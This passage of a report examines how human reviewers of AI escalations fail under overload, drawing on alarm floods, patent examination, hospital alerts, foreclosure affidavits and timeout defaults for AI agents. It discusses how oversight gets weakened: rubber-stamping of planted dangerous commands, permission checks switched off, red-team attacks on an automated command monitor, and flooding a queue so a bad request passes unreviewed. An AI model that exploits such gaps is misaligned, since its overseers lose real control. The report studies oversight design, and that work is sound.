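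HSE's principles call for every alarm to have a defined operator response. An AI system, however, escalates a case because it can't determine the right decision. If the right response were known in advance, engineers could usually program it and avoid the escalation, as Waymo did for dark traffic lights. Reviewers therefore can't work faster by following a fixed procedure, and training in such procedures will help them less than it helps plant operators.

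Another of HSE's principles does apply. An alarm should sound early enough for the operator to finish responding before the situation gets worse. An AI system likewise has to escalate a case early enough for a person to decide it in time, even after it has waited in the queue. That wait grows quickly in a crisis.

#### One fault or many cases

The alarms in a flood often point to the same fault, so an operator can safely ignore many of them. Stanton and colleagues cite a study in which seven alarms came up together, and the skilled operator never seemed to use more than four and often used only one. If the operator repairs the fault, the other alarms clear as their measurements return to normal.

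Escalations usually concern separate cases, so one decision can settle many of them only when they raise the same question. A reviewer who decides four of seven insurance claims leaves three customers without an answer. A flood of escalations is therefore harder to clear than a flood of alarms, but the work is easier to share. Twenty reviewers can judge twenty claims separately, whereas operators who divide up a flood of alarms may each miss the pattern that would identify the fault.

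An alarm flood ends when the rate of new alarms drops below five in ten minutes, but an escalation stays in the queue until somebody decides it or its deadline passes. In the example, an organisation that watched only the arrival rate would declare the crisis finished a day and a half before the reviewers cleared the backlog.

A plant's equipment usually keeps running while an alarm goes unanswered, as the pumps did at Milford Haven. An AI system that has deferred to a human may instead stop and wait, like the robotaxis at the dark junctions. Either can be dangerous, so designers have to decide before a crisis which is safer for their system.

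#### Priorities and acknowledgements

The priority shares for alarms would work well for the reviewers in the example. In the crisis, they can keep up with urgent cases as long as these make up no more than a quarter of the total, and the high and medium priorities together come to 20%. If 87% of cases were marked high, as at Milford Haven, the reviewers would get 835 high-priority cases an hour and have time for only 240.

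Keeping to those shares is harder with AI systems. Plant engineers can prioritise each alarm in advance by what would happen if nobody responded, but an AI system has to rate each case as it comes up, in conditions that may be new to it. The organisation can still track what share of escalations the systems mark as urgent, and a sudden rise would show that the label was becoming less useful.

Cancelling an alarm also leaves the plant as it was, whereas clearing an escalation decides the case. An operator who silences an alarm without reading it may still see the fault on another instrument, but once a reviewer clicks "approve" on an unread claim, the insurer pays it.

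## Why do overloaded reviewers approve everything or stop answering?

Overloaded reviewers tend to do whatever takes the least effort. When work stops until they answer and refusing takes longer than approving, they rubber-stamp, approving cases without examining them closely enough to catch an error. They often ignore requests that nothing forces them to answer.

Overloaded reviewers approve everything or stop answering partly because they lack time. They also get used to harmless requests, rarely see a real problem, and assume that a machine or a colleague has already checked. Their managers may notice a delay within hours but a missed error only months later, if ever.

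### Programmers who approve an AI agent's commands

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Most of these requests are harmless, but a bad command could delete a database or publish private data.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

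Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check, in which another AI model judges each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. Habituation is the obvious explanation, since a long run of harmless requests makes the next one look harmless too. Tiredness could have the same effect. The drop could also reflect differences between people, if the fastest clickers are the ones who reach 50 requests. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose when to make the swap at random.

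Habituation during the session can't fully explain the approvals, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early on. Some may not have understood it. Others may have brought habits from their own work, or cared little about damage to a test environment. Programmers whose own projects were at risk might read more carefully, so 13.6% could be too low for real work. It could also be too high, because people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

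Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and the comparison might come out differently with subtler ones. Still, the testers missed commands that should have been among the easiest to catch.

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans it puts to them. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate as 93% and blamed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. A plan concerns choices that the user cares about, and rejecting a bad one saves work later, whereas a request to run one command interrupts a task that the user wants to finish. But the two rates don't directly measure how carefully users review requests,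 because a user may reject a safe plan just to have the work done another way.

After 50 requests, testers refused a dangerous command about 5% of the time. In ordinary work, users refuse 3% of single requests. If the testers otherwise behaved like ordinary users, they were by then hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than any other.

Many users go further and stop the requests from appearing. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

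### When lack of time leads to approval

The experiment didn't vary how long testers had for each request, but the US Patent Office varies how much time its examiners have. The office's records help explain why hurried reviewers often say yes.

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and far enough from obvious to deserve a patent. The law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner must find and explain a reason to reject it but needs almost no justification to approve it. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a flaw is therefore supposed to grant the patent.

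*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) studied more than a million applications that the patent office finished processing between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion cuts an examiner's time per application by roughly 10% to 15%. In artificial intelligence, for instance, the time falls from 45.1 hours at pay grade 7 to 23.4 at grade 14. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners don't receive easier ones. The study followed the same examiners from grade to grade, so differences between lenient and strict examiners don't distort the result.

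Examiners granted more patents after each promotion. Between grades 7 and 14, the time they had for each application fell by about half, and their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis accounted for experience. The average grant rate across all applications was 68%. Examiners also based a smaller share of their rejections on obviousness, which takes especially long to establish because it can require combining several earlier documents.

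The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Many inventors also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application. Among these inventions, those that a US examiner approved at grade 14 were seven percentage points less likely to win approval from both foreign offices than those approved at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the US office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if all examiners had as much time as those at grade 7.

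Promotion changes other things too. For example, examiners at the highest grades can sign off decisions without a supervisor. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which don't bring that authority. They then fell as examiners spent longer in the same grade, which suggests that examiners learned to reject applications in less time until the next promotion cut their time again. Supervisors might still have informally relaxed their checks, so the study doesn't fully isolate the effect of time. However, it is better evidence on time pressure than a comparison of busy and idle reviewers, who may differ in many other ways.

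Time pressure can also lead to rejections. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Frakes and Wasserman found in other work that examiners often make rushed, poor-quality rejections near deadlines. A first rejection isn't final, because the applicant can reply and the examiner looks again. In research on examiners who work from home, Frakes concludes that leaving reviews until the deadline does harm mainly through delay, since later rounds have to correct the rushed work. Time pressure could lead to both grants and rejections if examiners grant when they lack the time to build a case for rejection, and reject when doing so lets them meet a deadline and finish the work later.

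The buttons an AI system gives its reviewers could have similar effects. In the example of 1,000 AI systems and 20 reviewers, each reviewer receives 48 escalations an hour during the crisis. Suppose a quick look takes one minute, approval takes one click, and a refusal requires a written explanation that takes three minutes. Looking at all 48 cases leaves 12 minutes, enough for four refusals. If ten cases deserve refusal, the reviewer must either approve six of them or fall behind. Adding a button marked "ask for more information" would let the reviewer put off the decision, but many of those cases would soon return to the queue.

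When reviewers don't have to decide every case, those who lack time leave some unanswered. The plant operators in the alarm experiments kept answering the important alarms and let the low-priority ones pile up.

### When requests go unanswered

Hospital staff can often close a reminder or leave an alarm ringing and carry on with other work. Studies in hospitals give the best measurements of how people come to ignore requests.

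*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. A typical clinician accepted about 19% of them. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. If that effect held for each added reminder, three more per visit would cut acceptance to about a third of what it was (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

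Repetition had a separate effect. About a quarter of the reminders had already appeared for the same patient in the same year, and each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats went with a 10% fall in acceptance. Clinicians dismissed 88% of repeats when they had dismissed the first reminder, and 52% when they had accepted it. An AI system that resends unanswered cases may therefore lead reviewers to think its requests aren't worth opening, as well as lengthening the queue.

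Some of the results count against two common explanations, heavy workload and habituation. Clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy workload didn't seem to matter in itself. But yearly totals can't show what happens in one overloaded hour, and Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure. They also tested for habituation by following six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season.

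Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, and an earlier randomised study that the paper cites found it. Over 36 weeks, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35%. Habituation may therefore depend on the kind of request. The testers who used Claude Code saw 50 or more similar prompts in one session, while the clinicians saw each new reminder among many others over months.

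Reviewers may also stop answering because real emergencies are rare among the alarms they receive. In experiments, people tend to respond to a warning about as often as it proves to be right, which psychologists call probability matching. Suppose that one alarm in ten is real and a person can't tell which. If they answer only one alarm in ten to match those odds, they will miss about nine in ten real emergencies, which is terrible if each miss is serious.

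Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours to see whether useless alarms slowed the nurses' responses. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation at the bedside, or should have. Among alarms about a patient's condition, only 13% were actionable in intensive care and 1% on the general ward. The researchers timed how long a nurse outside the room took to come or look in when a potentially critical alarm sounded.

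| Non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These are estimates from a statistical model. In the raw times from the ward, the delay was concentrated in the slowest responses. After 80 or more useless alarms, half the responses still came within about eight minutes, but a quarter took 58 minutes or longer. After fewer than 30 useless alarms, the slowest quarter took 18 minutes or longer.

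The study was too small to adjust for how ill each child was or how busy each nurse was. A nurse might also have stayed away for a good reason, such as another patient in greater need. The difference between the two highest groups was too small to rule out chance. The results are consistent with nurses learning to discount a patient's alarms, but they don't prove it.

In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's record for another purpose. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts and classed their effects as mainly negative in 30. In some cases, staff deliberately disabled the alarms, much as programmers turn off permission requests.

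Ignoring an escalation amounts to approving it if the default action is to approve. Drug warnings work in a similar way, because a doctor who closes one can go ahead with the prescription. In the New York records, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

### Unread affidavits in the US foreclosure crisis

After the financial crisis of 2008–09, a record number of US mortgages entered foreclosure, in which lenders take the homes of borrowers who stop paying (Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, 2012). In 23 states and other jurisdictions, this required a court case. A bank employee usually signed an affidavit, a sworn statement that the borrower was behind on payments and that the bank held the loan. Courts routinely decided these cases on the documents, without a trial, so they relied on the signer having checked the facts.

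The inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) investigated the five largest companies that managed HUD-insured mortgages. *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) reports that a number of employees admitted signing up to 600 documents a day, which is one every 48 seconds over eight hours without a break. Most checked only that their own name was typed correctly before signing.

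Affidavit signers at Wells Fargo told senior managers they couldn't handle the workload. In March 2008 the bank instead cut the time for processing affidavits from between five and seven days to one or two. Staff received documents by 9 am, had to return them by noon, and often signed more than 100 in that time. They were encouraged by email to set aside half an hour a day for signing. Signing 100 affidavits in half an hour would leave 18 seconds for each.

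One manager then began a planned two-week trial in which she and her staff would read and verify each affidavit before signing it, to find out how many people the work required. After a few days, the backlog was so large that senior managers noticed. They told her to stop the trial and go back to signing without reading.

At Bank of America, the number of documents signed each month varied from 4,000 in November 2009 to more than 64,000 the following April. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) found that the bank's performance reviews rated document staff partly on speed, against a standard of 49 affidavits an hour, or one every 73 seconds. The ten most frequent signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000 foreclosure documents in two years.

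Working so fast seemed acceptable because people trusted that the documents had already been checked. One Bank of America manager testified that she didn't check the figures because a vice president had told her someone already had. Employees said they relied on a system to make sure the documents were accurate, but none could describe it well. Staff in India were supposed to verify the sums owed, but witnesses couldn't explain how. Quality control staff mainly checked that the stamps on the documents were straight and legible.

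A review could also depend entirely on one employee. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) describes a team leader who testified to signing 400 affidavits a day, and up to 10,000 a month, without looking at the supporting records. Signing 400 in an eight-hour day allows 72 seconds for each, close to the 75 seconds per case that reviewers in the running example have during the crisis.

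The banks' incentives explain why reviewers approved affidavits instead of ignoring them. An unsigned affidavit held up a foreclosure, and a manager could see the backlog growing that same morning. A wrong one caused trouble only if a borrower or judge later challenged it. Penalties did eventually follow. In 2011 regulators published enforcement orders against the 14 largest mortgage servicers, according to the FDIC (2011), the US bank deposit insurer. The following year, the five companies that HUD's inspector general had investigated agreed to a proposed $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states.

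The investigations can't show how much of the rubber-stamping the surge caused, partly because the banks restricted investigators' access to staff and records. A Bank of America manager agreed that signing affidavits without reading them was standard practice in the industry, so the habit may have predated the crisis. But the surge left little chance of correcting it, as the trial at Wells Fargo showed.

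No AI system made these decisions, but trust and incentives could affect people who review AI escalations in the same way. A reviewer who sees a proposed decision with a confidence of 85% may find the figure reassuring, even though the system deferred because 85% was too low. If managers measure reviewers by cases closed per hour, approving the proposal is also the safest choice for the reviewer's career. If reviewers instead take the blame for wrong decisions and nobody counts unanswered cases, they do best to leave doubtful cases for someone else. Trust can also lead reviewers not to answer, if they expect the system to do something safe without a reply.

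### When approving nearly everything is correct

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking. Anthropic acknowledges that most of Claude Code's requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 3% of all requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. A person who refused 3% of requests at random would also approve 97%, but would let through 97% of the bad ones.

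Most of the unread affidavits may also have described real debts. The HUD Office of Inspector General checked the arithmetic in seven Bank of America affidavits. It found interest errors of $16 to $470, but the unpaid loan balance matched the insurance claim in all seven. Seven affidavits are too few to show how often borrowers suffered serious harm.

Careful review can cost more than the errors it prevents. Jotwell reports an estimate that doubling examination time would lead to about 80,000 fewer patents a year, saving more than $490 million in lawsuits and $110 million in challenges at the Patent Office. The extra time would cost $660 million. Slower review could still be worthwhile, because better first decisions might also save applicants money. The right amount of checking depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and an unenforced patent does less harm than a deleted database.

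This defence is weaker for escalations than for routine permission requests. An AI agent in manual mode asks about nearly everything it does, whereas a system that defers asks only about cases it finds doubtful. If it defers whenever its confidence is below 90%, and its confidence estimates are accurate, more than one in ten of the decisions it proposes in those cases should be wrong. Reviewers who approve 99% of them are probably missing errors, unless the system is so cautious that its doubtful cases nearly always turn out to be fine.

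An organisation can learn more by comparing refusals with actual errors than by watching the approval rate alone. The share of errors that reviewers catch can't exceed the share of cases they refuse divided by the share that are wrong. Suppose that on an ordinary day the 20 reviewers refuse 10% of proposed decisions, and 10% are wrong. In the crisis, 30% are wrong but reviewers still refuse 10%, so the approval rate stays at 90%. Even if every refusal is correct, they catch only a third of the errors. Of 960 decisions in an hour, 288 are wrong, and reviewers approve at least 192 of them.

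The manager can find the true error rate by having someone re-examine a random sample of approved cases, spending the full five minutes on each. Planted cases with known answers, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, measure the catch rate directly. Review time is a cruder measure. An approval after eight seconds on a file that takes two minutes to read is a rubber stamp, but a file that stayed open for five minutes may also have gone unread.

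Reviewers who leave some requests unanswered may be using scarce time well if they skip the right ones, for example by ignoring 500 trivial requests and answering every urgent one. To check whether they do, the organisation has to find out what happened in a sample of unanswered cases, including those whose deadlines have passed.

### Whether an emergency sharpens attention

People may pay more attention when they know that something serious is happening. A later study by Bonafide's group filmed 38 nurses for more than 500 hours. The nurses responded to alarms for a potentially fatal heart rhythm in about a minute on average, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*. Their average response to all alarms took more than ten minutes, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary on a US government patient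 safety site. Fewer than 1% of the alarms required action, yet the nurses had not stopped listening. They also responded faster if they had previously dealt with an alarm that needed treatment.

A high alarm rate barely slows responses to the most serious alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms in 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132. By the study's estimates, 100 more alarms an hour would delay confirmation by less than one second for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones.

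But staff in these hospitals could tell a serious alarm from a minor one before deciding whether to respond. The testers who used Claude Code had to read a command to find out it was dangerous, and the bank employees had to compare an affidavit with the loan records. Reviewers also often have to examine an escalation before they can see its danger, unless the AI system has correctly marked it as urgent.

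The crisis may also look unremarkable to reviewers. Foreclosures reached the signers as a taller stack of the same forms. Someone reviewing insurance claims during a storm would at least know about the storm, but might not know that it had made the AI system's usual proposals unreliable.

Reviewers' alertness could depend on how the crisis changes the share of escalated decisions that are wrong. Suppose that 16 of the usual 160 escalations an hour propose a wrong decision, or one in ten. If the crisis raises that share to 30%, reviewers find an error in every third or fourth case and have good reason to keep looking. If it instead adds 800 needless escalations an hour, the same 16 errors are spread among 960 cases, or one in 60, and reviewers have less time per case and less reason to expect a problem.

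Paying closer attention can't make up for too little time either. A fully alert reviewer with 75 seconds per case may examine a few cases properly and leave the rest unanswered.

None of these studies observed people reviewing AI escalations during a real crisis. The programmers were checking an AI agent on an ordinary day, the bank employees faced a crisis but had no AI system, and the hospital alarms came from monitors that don't propose decisions. To find out which effect is stronger, a researcher would need to count how many known errors the same reviewers caught and how many cases they never opened, both before and during a surge.

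## What should an AI system do when nobody answers in time?

When nobody answers in time, an AI system should take the action with the least expected harm. Which action that is depends on how long an answer will take, how much harm waiting will do and how likely the system's own decision is to be wrong. No single default suits every case, because refusing to act is usually safe for a purchase order but can be dangerous for a car in traffic.

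In a severe overload, AI systems take the default action in most cases. In the example of 1,000 AI systems and 20 reviewers, the crisis brings 960 escalations an hour and reviewers can judge 240. If every case has a ten-minute deadline, the systems take the default action in the other 720. On an ordinary day, the queueing formula predicts that only about one case in ten million will wait more than ten minutes for a free reviewer. At 160 cases an hour, that is about one case every seven years, so an organisation might not find out what its default does until a crisis.

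### Four possible defaults

The system can proceed with its own answer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and AI agents, gives the example of a customer who has two orders and mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a person what the customer meant, and uses a preset answer if nobody replies in time. This works when mistakes are easy to correct. It fails in an overload, because the human check disappears when the systems are least reliable. Someone could also flood the queue so that a bad request goes through unreviewed.

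Holding the case suits actions that are hard to undo and can safely wait. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents in companies, requires human approval for actions such as permanently blocking a bank account or releasing sensitive information. If nobody answers, the system cancels the action or keeps it on hold, depending on the organisation's settings. Holding fails when the harm grows during the wait. Holding also keeps the case in the queue, which in the example takes 36 hours to clear after the crisis. Cancelling and proceeding both close the case. If the systems closed every case at its ten-minute deadline, the queue would return to normal about half an hour after the crisis.

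A limited, reversible step can reduce the harm of waiting without settling the case. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) models this for software assistants that arrange meetings. If a user may be late and doesn't reply, colleagues waste time in the meeting room. The assistant can postpone the meeting to give the user longer to answer. Such a step fails when it does more harm than its designers expected, or when the system repeats it too often, since a meeting postponed five times is in effect cancelled.

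The system can also pass the case to another automated check, which suits frequent decisions that need an answer within seconds. Claude Code, for example, has a check that judges an agent's commands in place of the user. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack this check. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the check probably misses a different share of ordinary dangerous commands. A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it is checking. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

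An automated check can also send work back to people. If Claude Code's check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent returns to asking the user for approval. Suppose a check with this rule blocks 2% of actions on an ordinary day and 30% in a crisis, each independently of the others. The chance that it blocks three given actions in a row rises from 0.0008% to 2.7%, more than 3,000 times as high. Real blocks probably cluster, because an agent that can't finish a task may keep trying similar commands, so the increase would be smaller. But many sessions could still start asking for manual approval in the same hour, adding work for people who are already overloaded.

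### Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of proceeding

A simple rule can choose between holding a case and proceeding with it. The system should hold the case when

cost per hour of waiting × expected wait in hours < chance of error × loss from an error

The rule assumes that the reviewer will eventually get the case right.

Suppose an insurer's system has a 30% chance of being wrong about a burst-pipe claim, and a mistake would cost £1,000. The expected cost of proceeding is 0.3 × £1,000 = £300. A new case at the end of the example's four-hour crisis waits 12 hours. If the customer has turned off the water and each hour of waiting costs £10, holding the claim costs £120, so the system should hold it. If water is still damaging the floor at £50 an hour, holding costs £600, so the system should proceed.

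The insurer could instead pay for an emergency plumber at once and leave the rest of the claim for a reviewer. Suppose this costs £80 on average, including any harm that continues during the wait and the chance that the insurer didn't owe the money. In the crisis, it costs less than either alternative. On an ordinary day, a decision takes about five minutes, nearly all of it review time, so holding is cheapest.

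| Cost of waiting | Time to a decision | Hold | Proceed | Limited step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 an hour | 5 minutes | £1 | £300 | £80 |
| £10 an hour | 12 hours | £120 | £300 | £80 |
| £50 an hour | 5 minutes | £4 | £300 | £80 |
| £50 an hour | 12 hours | £600 | £300 | £80 |

If no limited step is available, the best default can change during the crisis. For the claim that costs £50 per hour of delay, holding and proceeding cost the same when the wait is six hours. The wait reaches six hours two hours into the crisis and stays above that until 18 hours after the crisis ends. The system should therefore hold such claims at first, proceed with those that arrive over the next 20 hours, and then hold them again. For the claim that costs £10 per hour of delay, proceeding would be cheaper only if the wait passed 30 hours, which it never does.

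The rule counts only the harm to the case itself. A held case also delays the cases behind it, so an organisation that applies the rule to each case separately will hold too many.

### Why a crisis makes the costs hard to estimate

The chance of error is hard to estimate because the system's past accuracy may no longer apply. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which studies when language models should hand decisions to people, proves that the expected cost rises as the model's confidence moves further from its true accuracy. If the system in the example estimates its chance of error at 30% and the true figure is 70%, proceeding has an expected cost of £700, so holding the leaking-pipe claim for £600 would have been cheaper.

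The system can estimate the expected wait by dividing the backlog by review capacity, but capacity may fall during the crisis. If unfamiliar cases take ten minutes each instead of five, a 12-hour wait becomes 24 hours. If reviewers take urgent cases first, the wait for an ordinary case also depends on how many urgent ones arrive later. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* allows for this uncertainty by giving a probability that a person will respond by any given time. Probabilities learned on ordinary days would be badly wrong in the crisis, because they would predict an answer within minutes.

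The harm from each hour of waiting may also rise as more systems wait. One stationary car delays a few drivers, but hundreds can block ambulances. Proceeding without an answer can also cause losses that add up. If the default approves 720 cases an hour and 30% of those approvals are wrong, it makes 216 errors an hour, which cost £216,000 at £1,000 each. If criminals discover which claims the system is approving unchecked, they will send more of them. An organisation could cap the total amount that default decisions put at risk and hold further cases once it reaches the cap.

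A limited step is attractive when estimates are this poor, because its cost usually depends less on them. A step costing £80 is better than proceeding unless the chance of error is below 8%. For the leaking pipe, it is also better than holding unless an answer will come within about an hour and a half. The insurer should therefore send a plumber whether the wait will be six hours or 24.

### Automatic trips in process plants

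After the Milford Haven explosion, Britain's HSE recommended that ultimate plant safety should not rest on an operator's response to an alarm. A former HSE inspector explains why at Human Factors 101. Even if the alarm equipment works perfectly, a person still has to notice the alarm, diagnose the cause, work out a response and carry it out in time. If each step goes right 97% of the time, all four go right only 89% of the time.

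HSE's technical guidance similarly assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might reduce this to one in 100. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* therefore treats an ordinary safety alarm as reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. If a vessel would otherwise overfill once in ten years, a company can claim that the alarm and its operator reduce this to once in 100 years. A company that claims a greater reduction must treat the alarm, including the operator's response, as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a stricter standard.

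In the example's crisis, reviewers reach only a quarter of the cases within the ten-minute deadline. If they judged all of those correctly and the default let the rest through, three-quarters of the errors would still go uncaught. Review would then reduce risk by a factor of only about 1.3, so even a factor of ten is far too high an estimate.

Many plants have automatic trips, which shut equipment down when a measurement passes a set limit, without waiting for a person. Foord explains in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing* that, in a typical design, an alarm sounds first so that the operator can correct the problem and keep production going. If the operator doesn't act, the trip shuts the process down. Under HSE's guidance, a trip should not normally reset itself, so a person decides when to restart, with the plant already in a safe state.

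A trip should also be independent enough of the ordinary controls that one fault doesn't disable both. An equivalent for AI systems would be a fixed limit on how much money they can pay out in an hour. The limit would still work if the systems' confidence estimates were wrong, because it doesn't use them.

After a fuel tank overflowed and caused an explosion at the Buncefield depot in December 2005, British investigators required depots to prevent overfilling by independent, automatic means, according to Process Engineering's *'Raising the bar' for safety*. Some people in the industry thought this went too far. The investigators replied that without a fixed requirement, companies could use risk assessments to justify leaving the protection out.

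Buncefield already had a trip, but it didn't work. Foord reports that it moved into its test position unless someone locked it correctly, which nobody at the site had realised. At the Sayano–Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Russia in 2009, the trips needed electricity to close the floodgates, and the power failed during the accident. Foord says 75 people drowned. An AI system's default action could fail in the same way if it depends on a network or server that the crisis has disabled.

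HSE warns that the chance of a hidden fault in an automatic safety system grows until someone finds and repairs the fault. Such systems can also trip when nothing is wrong. A plant loses some production in a false trip and its operators can restart it, but a false trip across 1,000 AI systems might stop payments or deliveries for thousands of people, so the limits that trigger it also need to be set carefully.

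### Blocking every action that nobody can review

Besanson applies a similar principle to AI agents in SARC, the 2026 design that models escalation as a queue. If no reviewer can answer within an action's reversibility window, the time left to undo it easily, the system treats the action as denied. When requests arrive at least as fast as reviewers can handle them (a utilisation of 1 or more), it therefore blocks every action they don't reach in time. In the paper's purchasing example, a large order fails if nobody approves it within ten minutes.

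Besanson argues that letting actions proceed when no reviewer answers would make the escalation rule useless under load, even though the European Union's AI Act still requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems at those times. The argument is strong for purchase orders, because a company whose order is denied keeps its money and can usually order later. In SARC, a timeout also ends the agent's task, whereas a human refusal sends the agent back to plan something else. Ending the task prevents the agent from immediately sending reviewers another version of the same request, though whoever started the task may start it again.

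In a simulation, Besanson compared SARC with other ways of controlling a purchasing agent, using 50 runs of 1,000 orders each. When auditors checked orders only after the agent had placed them, an average of about 27 large orders per run went through without the required approval. SARC let none through. But the two simulated reviewers were busy only about 42% of the time, so the test provides little evidence of how SARC would perform in an overload. The results also don't count good orders that the system refused because nobody answered.

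Those refusals could be expensive in a crisis. Suppose that the proposed decision is wrong in 216 of the example's 720 unanswered cases an hour and right in the other 504. Refusing all 720 prevents £216,000 of losses, but is worthwhile only if refusing a right decision costs less than about £430 on average (£216,000/504).

### When stopping is dangerous

Denying an action is safe only if doing nothing leaves things much as they were. A moving vehicle has to do something while it waits for an answer. The UK government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021) examines the international rules for automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its own speed at up to 60 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before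 doing so, unless it has a severe fault.

The government acknowledged that a car stopped in its lane endangers vehicles approaching from behind, and it regarded stopping there as a last resort. To make such stops rarer, it proposed a legal duty for drivers to respond. That duty is reasonable when each car has its own driver, but it would do little for a remote worker with dozens of cars waiting, who can't answer them all at once.

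Stopping can also create more work for people. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reports that in many incidents with automated vehicles, emergency workers had to contact remote staff or disable the self-driving system by hand. *Automated vehicles* (2026) examined how vehicles could leave a stopped state after various faults, and concluded that remote and on-site help both seem indispensable as these vehicles become more common. If hundreds of vehicles stop together, as robotaxis did in San Francisco, stopping worsens the shortage of people that triggered it.

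This is the best argument for letting a car proceed at a junction where the traffic lights are out, as Waymo now does during regional outages. But a crash can kill someone, so even a small chance of error may outweigh a traffic jam. The car may also be able to avoid the choice, for example by taking another route or by pulling over before the junction, where it could wait for an answer without blocking the road.

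## Can escalations be reduced or grouped before they reach people?

Organisations can often reduce the number of escalations that reach people. This saves the most work when many cases share a cause and one decision can settle them all. Hiding or sorting requests helps less, because people still have to make the same decisions. Any of these methods can also make people miss a case that needed separate attention.

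In the example of 1,000 AI systems and 20 reviewers, 960 escalations arrive each hour during the crisis and the reviewers can judge 240. The organisation would have to remove three-quarters of the escalations just to stop the backlog growing.

### Removing requests that need no action

Process plants cut unnecessary alarms through a review called rationalisation. Engineers write down what causes each alarm, what happens if nobody responds, and what the operator should do. Control Global's *The dynamic world of alarms* gives the main test as "What if the operator does nothing?" If little harm would follow, the engineers remove the alarm.

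They also stop one measurement from repeatedly setting off the same alarm. They can do this by delaying the alarm until the measurement has been over its limit for some time, or by keeping it on until the measurement is well back within the limit.

An organisation could apply the same test to escalations by looking for types of case where reviewers never change the AI system's proposal. If reviewers have examined 300 such cases carefully and changed none, the share that needs changing is probably below 1% (a rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3/300). The system could then decide those cases itself. But this evidence comes from ordinary days, so a cautious organisation would want people to resume reviewing these cases in a crisis, when reviewers have the least time.

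Pruning rarely prevents floods by itself. A 2006 project by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group, found that better alarm settings made floods much smaller but still left more alarms than operators could handle, according to Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*. Honeywell's *Best Practices in Alarm Management* (2009) reports that when the consortium benchmarked its members, it found that plants can sustain recommended average alarm rates, but no console stayed below ten alarms in ten minutes the whole time. If pruning halved the escalations in the example, 480 an hour would still arrive during the crisis, twice what the reviewers can judge.

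### Changing the alarms when conditions change

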